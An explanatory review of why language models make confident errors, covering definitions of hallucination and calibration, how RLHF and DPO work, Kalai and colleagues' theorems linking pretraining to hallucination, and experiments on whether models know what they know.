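# Confident errors of language models on new tasks, and whether human feedback corrects them

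## What hallucination, calibration and training on human feedback are

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. These systems answer many questions correctly, but they also give wrong answers, often in the same confident tone, which makes it hard for users to tell which answers are wrong.

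Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and none searched the web. GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Its only hedge was that the letters have several meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters.

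Researchers disagree about whether training on human feedback corrects language models' confident errors on new tasks or makes them worse. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what the terms mean, so this section starts with definitions.

### Hallucination

Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition does not specify what the statement should be checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who studies general question answering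 would not, because it is true.

A model can contradict the text it was given, or it can contradict facts about the world. It makes the first kind of error if it is given a report that a company missed analysts' expectations and writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. It makes the second kind if, with no document supplied, it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The PGGB answers are errors of the second kind. A faithful summary of a mistaken article also makes only the second kind of error, because it repeats a falsehood from its source.

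Older work divides hallucinations differently, into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which add something that cannot be verified from the source, whether or not it is true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, keeps both terms but defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, an answer that was correct when the training data were collected but has since gone out of date is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. The definition also matters for reading older results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that its model InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as its predecessor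 GPT-3, but it counted hallucinations only on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input.

Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that an evaluation should not merge them. For example, a guess given with an honest 60% confidence is a different claim from the same guess stated as fact.

### Calibration

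Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

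ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers as the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right.

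| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All | 200 | 130 | ECE = 0.10 | Brier score = 0.245 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. Seventy right answers and thirty wrong ones add up to 25, or 0.25 per answer. At 60% confidence, a right answer scores 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, so sixty right answers and forty wrong ones average 0.24.

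Forty of the hundred answers in the 60% row are false, but the row adds nothing to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model can often be wrong, provided that it is wrong at the rate its confidence implies. Good calibration therefore does not by itself prevent hallucination. If the model asserts all hundred answers without stating its 60% confidence, the user receives forty false answers presented as fact.

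*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes weaknesses of ECE. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and a model can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the example, a confidence of 65% for every answer brings the ECE to zero but no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Lowering confidence from 90% to 70% on only the overconfident answers also brings the ECE to zero, and it keeps the two groups apart. This second repair has a slightly lower, and so better, Brier score (0.225 against 0.2275), because the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

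A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5, and the model in the table scores about 0.55. Correcting the confidence of the 90% group doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

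### Four things that go by the name of confidence

All of these measures need a confidence figure for each answer, and researchers obtain it in ways that do not measure the same thing.

**The probability of the next token.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could follow. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers often adjust for length. This is the probability of one particular wording, so an answer that the model could phrase in ten ways has its probability split among them. It also depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given on four question sets and measured the length-adjusted token probability of those same answers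 in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

**The probability of an answer option.** In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can read off the probabilities of the option labels alone and rescale them to add up to one. This removes the problem of wording, but the resulting figure only measures how strongly the model favors one option over the others listed. A model that doesn't know the answer may still give one option a high probability because the others look implausible. Raw option probabilities can also be too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 4.1 before converting them into probabilities, which flattened the distribution and lowered the ECE to 0.046.

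**Stated confidence** is the certainty a model writes out, as a number or a phrase. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for a score from 0 to 10. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to choose among ten labels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence is generated text, so a model may write "95%" because that is how confident answers usually read. Stated confidence is the only one of these figures that most users see.

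**The choice to answer or abstain.** Whether a model answers or abstains, for instance by saying "I don't know", depends on its confidence and on a threshold, the confidence level below which it abstains. Two models with identical confidence but different thresholds will therefore produce very different numbers of false answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 four-option questions, with a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Abstention ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the main analysis, which excluded a fifth model, a Llama model, because it abstained on only 4%.

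These signals are only loosely related. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, option probability and stated confidence correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention independently of the other. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between the two signals from one question to the next. The two signals also differ in level. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) stated a confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their own average token probability.

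Many apparent contradictions in this literature arise because studies measure different kinds of confidence. According to Kim and Kang, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probability did better on less common questions. In their own experiment, Kim and Kang kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed and changed where they read the token probability. This reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. A report that some kind of training ruined a model's calibration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

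Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define miscalibration more broadly in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*, and two of their four categories are relevant here. "Semantic" miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence in a claim and the truth of the claim. "Metacognitive" miscalibration is a mismatch between a model's estimate of its own competence and its actual competence, which affects its decisions about when to answer, look something up or ask. One can occur without the other. For example, a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because its training favored responsiveness. The remaining categories cover outputs that fail to follow a requested probability distribution (GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10) and outputs that are too uniform. These have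 less to do with whether a given answer is true.

### What it means to apply a model directly to a new task

A task is new to a model if the model has had no training specific to it. Applying the model directly means putting the task into the prompt without changing the model's parameters. The prompt may contain only an instruction (zero-shot use) or also a few worked examples (few-shot use). Ouyang and colleagues give "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of a zero-shot prompt, and two finished frog stories followed by a request for another as an example of a few-shot prompt.

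People use both base and chat models in this way. A base model, also called a pretrained model, has learned only to predict text and usually needs examples to pick up the format. A chat model has been trained further and will normally follow a plain instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave base models two examples and chat models an instruction, so differences between the two kinds of model may be partly due to the prompts.

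A task can be more or less new to a model. Pretraining text covers so much that it likely includes some version of almost any task, and a chat model's later training covers many kinds of request. A familiar kind of task can also require an unfamiliar fact. For example, spelling out an abbreviation is an ordinary request, but three leading chatbots failed to spell out PGGB correctly.

### From text predictor to chat model

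Pretraining adjusts a model to assign high probability to the text that actually comes next. Kalai and colleagues argue that this objective itself creates pressure towards confident errors. Post-training is all the training that follows. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT is the standard example. To build it, Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

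*Supervised fine-tuning.* The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some their own and some from users of OpenAI's systems. The researchers then trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, now on examples of an assistant behaving well.

*The reward model.* Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the next step collects comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a single score, r. The method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

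P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes the pairwise loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores both answers equally, it gives each a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, it gives that preference an 88% probability, and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

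The formula has no term for truth or calibration, so these can affect the result only through the choices of the people who compare the answers. In this case the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

*Reinforcement learning.* The fine-tuned model now writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scores them with no person involved. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

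reward for an answer = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If the new model has made an answer twice as likely as it was, its score drops by 0.69β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from always giving the same high-scoring answer.

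They also give the solution that this training aims at, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the reward model scores the likelier answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds in favor of that answer then grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises from 60% to 92%. The score is the only new information the model has received about the question. The higher probability may be justified if the raters behind the score preferred answers of that sort because they were true, but if they preferred them because they sounded sure, the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

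Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula so that the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as its reward, and uses that reward directly in the pairwise loss. The model can then learn from the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and in theory it arrives at the same reweighted probabilities.

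## The view that pretraining itself produces confident errors

Some researchers argue that confident errors begin in pretraining, before anyone gives a model feedback. They argue that a pretrained model produces falsehoods because it predicts text well, and would do so even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave the first version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalized it in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they revised into the 2026 paper that contains the PGGB example. Theorems 1, 2 and 3 in the 2026 paper are Corollary 1, Theorem 1 and Theorem 2 in the preprint.

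Kalai and Vempala illustrate the idea with an invented sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" helps the person typing. But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind unaided, nearly all of them will be false, because far more false sentences of this form are possible than true ones. A good predictor still has to give such sentences some probability, since people write them.

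### Writing an answer is at least as hard as checking one

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given an answer, decide whether it is valid. Half the test items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible wrong answers. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every answer. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to label an answer valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 then links the two tasks:

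error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model writes an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule labels wrongly.

|V| is the number of valid answers, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

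The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For the group of answers that each get a probability above 1/|E| from the model, δ is the gap between the group's total probability under the model and its actual share of the training text.

The proof splits the answers at the threshold. Above the threshold, the rule's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid answers that it labels invalid. Twice their weight in the test equals the share of the training text that lies below the threshold, and the model's own probability below the threshold is within δ of that share. At most |V| valid answers lie there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for only a little of the model's probability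 below the threshold, and the rest must fall on errors.

A single birthday question shows how the terms behave. Suppose the training text always gives the person's true date, and compare four possible models:

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum error rate from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
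| Always gives the true date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |

The model in the top row is calibrated and almost always wrong. It gives each date a probability of about 0.3%, which matches how often it is right, but its output states a single date. Only the wording is confident, and the model copied that wording from text by people who knew the dates. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off and say it has no idea, because documents rarely contain retractions of that sort.

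The models in the bottom two rows both have the largest possible δ, and Theorem 1 sets no minimum error rate for either. One never errs and the other always does. A model must therefore be miscalibrated to avoid errors on facts it cannot know, but miscalibration does not guarantee that it avoids them.

### Why next-token training keeps δ small

Since a large δ would cancel the bound, the argument depends on pretraining making δ small. Pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the text that actually occurred. Suppose a model puts 30% of its probability on answers above the threshold, but these answers make up 50% of the training text. If the probability of each of these answers is multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so raising s slightly lowers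 the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 7/3, where the model gives the group exactly 50%.

Kalai and colleagues show that the size of this slope always equals δ. If a model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, and training continues until no small change helps, δ should end up near zero. This is a weak requirement, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

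They conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their measure of miscalibration, δ, compares how often the model writes certain things with how often the training text contains them. Users care about a different kind of calibration, which is whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A chatbot that declines to guess unknown birthdays has a large δ because its training text is full of birthdays, but the confidence it states in its other answers could still match their accuracy perfectly. The theorem therefore gives developers no reason to accept a chatbot whose stated percentages are too high.

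The mathematics does not imply that finished products must hallucinate. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they attribute the errors that persist after post-training to benchmarks that reward guessing.

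### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 is informative only if the misclassification rate is high. Kalai and colleagues look for a case where the rate must be high by considering arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, for example, no algorithm can work it out.

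They then estimate how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new. If the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then roughly 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and the later papers call it the singleton rate. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to birthdays it was not trained on, and since the training data doesn't show which dates are right, nearly all of that probability goes to wrong ones.

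Theorem 3 turns this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability for any algorithm trained on N examples:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The formula uses the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as meaning that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula gives a lower minimum. With 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the second term is 0.0055. If δ is zero and N is one million examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.118, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.118, or about 8%. With a hundred million examples, it is about 18%.

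The theorem's second half, by contrast, describes an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and whose error rate stays below a certain limit, again with at least 99% probability.

| Birthday examples (N) | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the algorithm in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
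| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The slogan therefore applies only in the limit of very large training sets, and even there the guaranteed minimum is 19.5%, because the second term does not shrink as N grows. N counts only examples of the kind of fact in question, so a narrow class of facts may never have enough examples for the bound to be informative. With a million examples, the theorem is compatible with an error rate of either 8% or 21% for the best calibrated model.

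Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since Theorem 3 already allows for them. A model trained on such text learns to write "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text, regardless of which birthdays the model hasn't learned.

The theory predicts different error rates for different kinds of facts. Texts mention most country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theory also predicts few errors in references to books and articles, because authors advertise their work and most titles appear repeatedly. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Both papers acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is that models store titles less reliably than a database would. These errors do not contradict the bound, which is a minimum, but they show that rare facts are only part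 of the explanation.

### How much depends on the premises

Some of the assumptions favor the model. One is that the training text contains no errors, whereas real text contains errors that models can repeat. Another, in Theorem 3, is that each fact can be worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher than their bound when either assumption is dropped, but they do not prove it.

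The number of wrong answers matters more. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. Theorem 2, the version with prompts, divides the largest number of valid answers to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A single yes-or-no question among the prompts therefore makes the bound uninformative for questions about birthdays too. The result is informative only for one kind of question at a time, and only where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. Theorem 4 covers multiple-choice questions separately.

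Checking calibration at a single threshold strengthens the argument, because the conclusion then follows from a weaker condition than low ECE. A critic could question whether real training reaches the point where δ vanishes. The slope argument concerns the loss on the whole distribution of text, while training lowers the loss on a finite sample. A model that only recites its training examples makes no errors, and its δ is roughly the singleton rate, so the two terms cancel. Developers don't want such a model, but a model that partly memorizes its data moves some way toward it.

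Retrieval changes the situation most, because it can supply facts missing from the training data. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models that search. This is true of Theorem 1, which holds for any way of assigning probabilities to answers. Theorem 3, however, covers only algorithms that have nothing but the N training examples to go on, so it doesn't apply when a search turns up the obituary with the missing date. Kalai and Vempala see a case for consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training data.

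### Whether giving up calibration would help

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, even an uncalibrated model cannot say new things without making errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Under two of the original assumptions (true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true), most of an innovating model's new statements are false, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new output is false.

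If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, almost all of them are false because truths are rare, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the right ones. Within the framework, the model can therefore avoid hallucination completely only by never saying anything new.

This amounts to a criticism of the 2024 paper's title, since calibration is only one of several routes to hallucination. Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates by definition if it writes a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain. Their own experiment has the same limitation, because the judges only decided whether each output could pass as a customer review. In that experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350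 reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays. It fails when a model can learn a rule or get feedback on which of its new statements are wrong. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

### An experimental test

Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. They cite Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2026.

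The researchers needed to control how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 movie facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some facts more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

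If calibration were perfect, the bound would require a rise to nearly 100%. The lower figure is consistent with the bound only because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to verify the inequality itself. They used it as a qualitative guide because they found that the size of each effect varied a good deal with the model and the data.

They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons. To test the role of calibration, the researchers made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the data. At a singleton rate of about 28%, showing 5% of the biographies to T5-Small ten times near the end of training cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its errors on direct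 factual questions stayed about level, while those of a normally trained model kept falling.

In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. This fits the birthday table, where a large δ makes fewer errors possible but not certain.

The experiments support the direction of the theory under controlled conditions, but they do not measure the effect in a large model pretrained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the singleton rate of most kinds of facts. The corroboration is also less independent than it appears from the citation. The paper thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the two men's initials and affiliations.

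### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A separate branch of theory finds a similar conflict without using calibration. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. After each one, an algorithm must produce a new string, and it is never told whether that string is in the language. The algorithm wins if, after some finite point, every string it produces is in the language.

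They proved that a single algorithm can win for every countable list of languages. This was unexpected, because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that an algorithm often cannot identify the language from examples. The algorithm wins by narrowing what it produces. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, and the examples so far are 16, 48 and 80. Multiples of 16 are valid under every candidate that fits these examples, so the algorithm produces only those. If the language is the even numbers, it leaves out seven-eighths of them.

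Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm must give up breadth in this way to stay valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that it must for most collections of languages, at least if it generates text token by token, as language models do. If such a model can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen, it will also produce invalid ones. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar results. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the conflict under every formal definition of breadth in that earlier work.

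Those definitions are demanding, and validity and breadth conflict less when a model only has to cover a share of the language. If the strings have a fixed ranking, for instance by importance, a valid generator can always cover half of them, but no more than half can be guaranteed because the adversary can claim the rest first. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) concludes that validity and breadth are compatible by this measure but conflict when breadth means covering every large region of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, calculate exactly how much local coverage is possible. For some collections, none is possible, so a generator that is always valid may have to neglect whole topics or styles. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, as they do in the internal representations of language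 models, better coverage of one possible language can mean worse coverage of another.

These theorems are little help in predicting how often a chatbot will be wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues count it as a failure if a model gives even a tiny probability to one invalid string. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every hallucination rate, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. The paper leaves open when tolerating more errors would allow more breadth.

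Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the algorithm also sees strings labeled as outside the language, it can achieve validity and full breadth without conflict for every countable collection. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such negative examples. The comparison is imperfect because the labels in their proof are always correct, while raters do not always prefer the true answer.

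### Errors of reasoning and unfamiliar tasks

The singleton argument does not extend to facts that follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about whether 572 is less than 120,523, because the model can learn the rule from other examples. Theorem 1 still applies to such questions, but it can't be used to make a prediction without measuring how badly the model misclassifies answers.

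In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and the correct answer is 1. They attribute the mistake mainly to the model's poor fit for the task, since it reads text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than in letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Spelling the word out removed the error without any new facts. Other tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, are computationally infeasible, and the theorem implies that a calibrated model will err on them.

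The proof also doesn't cover tasks unlike the training text, because Theorem 2 assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. One of their examples is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and can cause a model to answer wrongly.

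The assurance about calibration is even weaker on such tasks because δ is a single figure for all prompts. A kind of task that makes up 0.1% of prompts can change δ by at most 0.001, however badly calibrated the model is on it. A pretrained model could therefore satisfy the theorem's calibration condition almost perfectly and still be highly overconfident on a task it has rarely or never seen.

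## Whether a pretrained model's confidence holds up on a new task

Many researchers report that pretrained models are well calibrated, but experiments, sometimes in the same paper, also show that they can be badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Both findings can be true because calibration tends to hold when a task resembles pretraining text and the prompt makes the answer format clear, and often fails when either condition is missing.

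### Choosing between listed options

Much of the case that pretrained models are well calibrated originates in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, a list of options labeled (A), (B) and so on, and the word "Answer". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each label.

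The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on BIG-bench, a collection of very varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They also matched well on LogiQA, whose logic problems the models found hard, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration was usually good without worked examples, and it improved with five examples and with model size. Accuracy and calibration error showed no clear relation across the BIG-bench tasks, so a model could do poorly on a task and still have suitably low confidence in its answers.

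These results depended on the format. Calibration got worse when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of a single letter. It also got worse when the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", which is correct whenever the removed option was correct. The 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and its accuracy fell sharply. Adding five or twenty examples to the prompt did not fix this.

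The probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options normally show only how likely each option is relative to the others. But picking "none of the above" requires judging that every other option is wrong. Open questions also require that kind of judgment, because they don't come with a list that is sure to contain the right answer.

### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then showed the models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability a model gave to "true" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

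Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. A model's own answer is by definition one that it rates as plausible, and models of every size were better at sorting right from wrong among the answers of smaller models. P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples, mostly staying close to 50%, but became reasonably well calibrated with twenty examples. The examples improved AUROC only slightly, which suggests that the models could already rank their answers and mainly needed to learn what level of confidence suited the task.

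However, the researchers drew these examples from the same test as the questions. Someone with a truly new task may have no solved examples to show the model, a situation closer to the one in which P(True) did badly.

### Predicting whether it will know the answer

A model could also estimate, before answering, whether it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of those answers were right. Then they tested the predictor on other subjects and compared it with a version trained on four subjects.

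| Test | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier score | Trained on four subjects: AUROC | Trained on four subjects: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

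On story completion, the predictor trained on trivia had a Brier score much worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, because it gave low probabilities to nearly every question, including those the model could answer. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, but its level of confidence did not carry over, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor whose training included arithmetic.

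Most of these errors were toward underconfidence. But on the school math problems, training on more subjects turned underconfidence into overconfidence, even as the ranking improved. So it would be hard to correct the predictor in advance for a subject it hadn't been tested on.

P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what this particular model knows. To check, the researchers trained predictors for two models with different pretraining data and compared their predictions on questions that only one model got right. On the questions that only model A got right, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The predictors picked up something specific to each model, but the differences were small.

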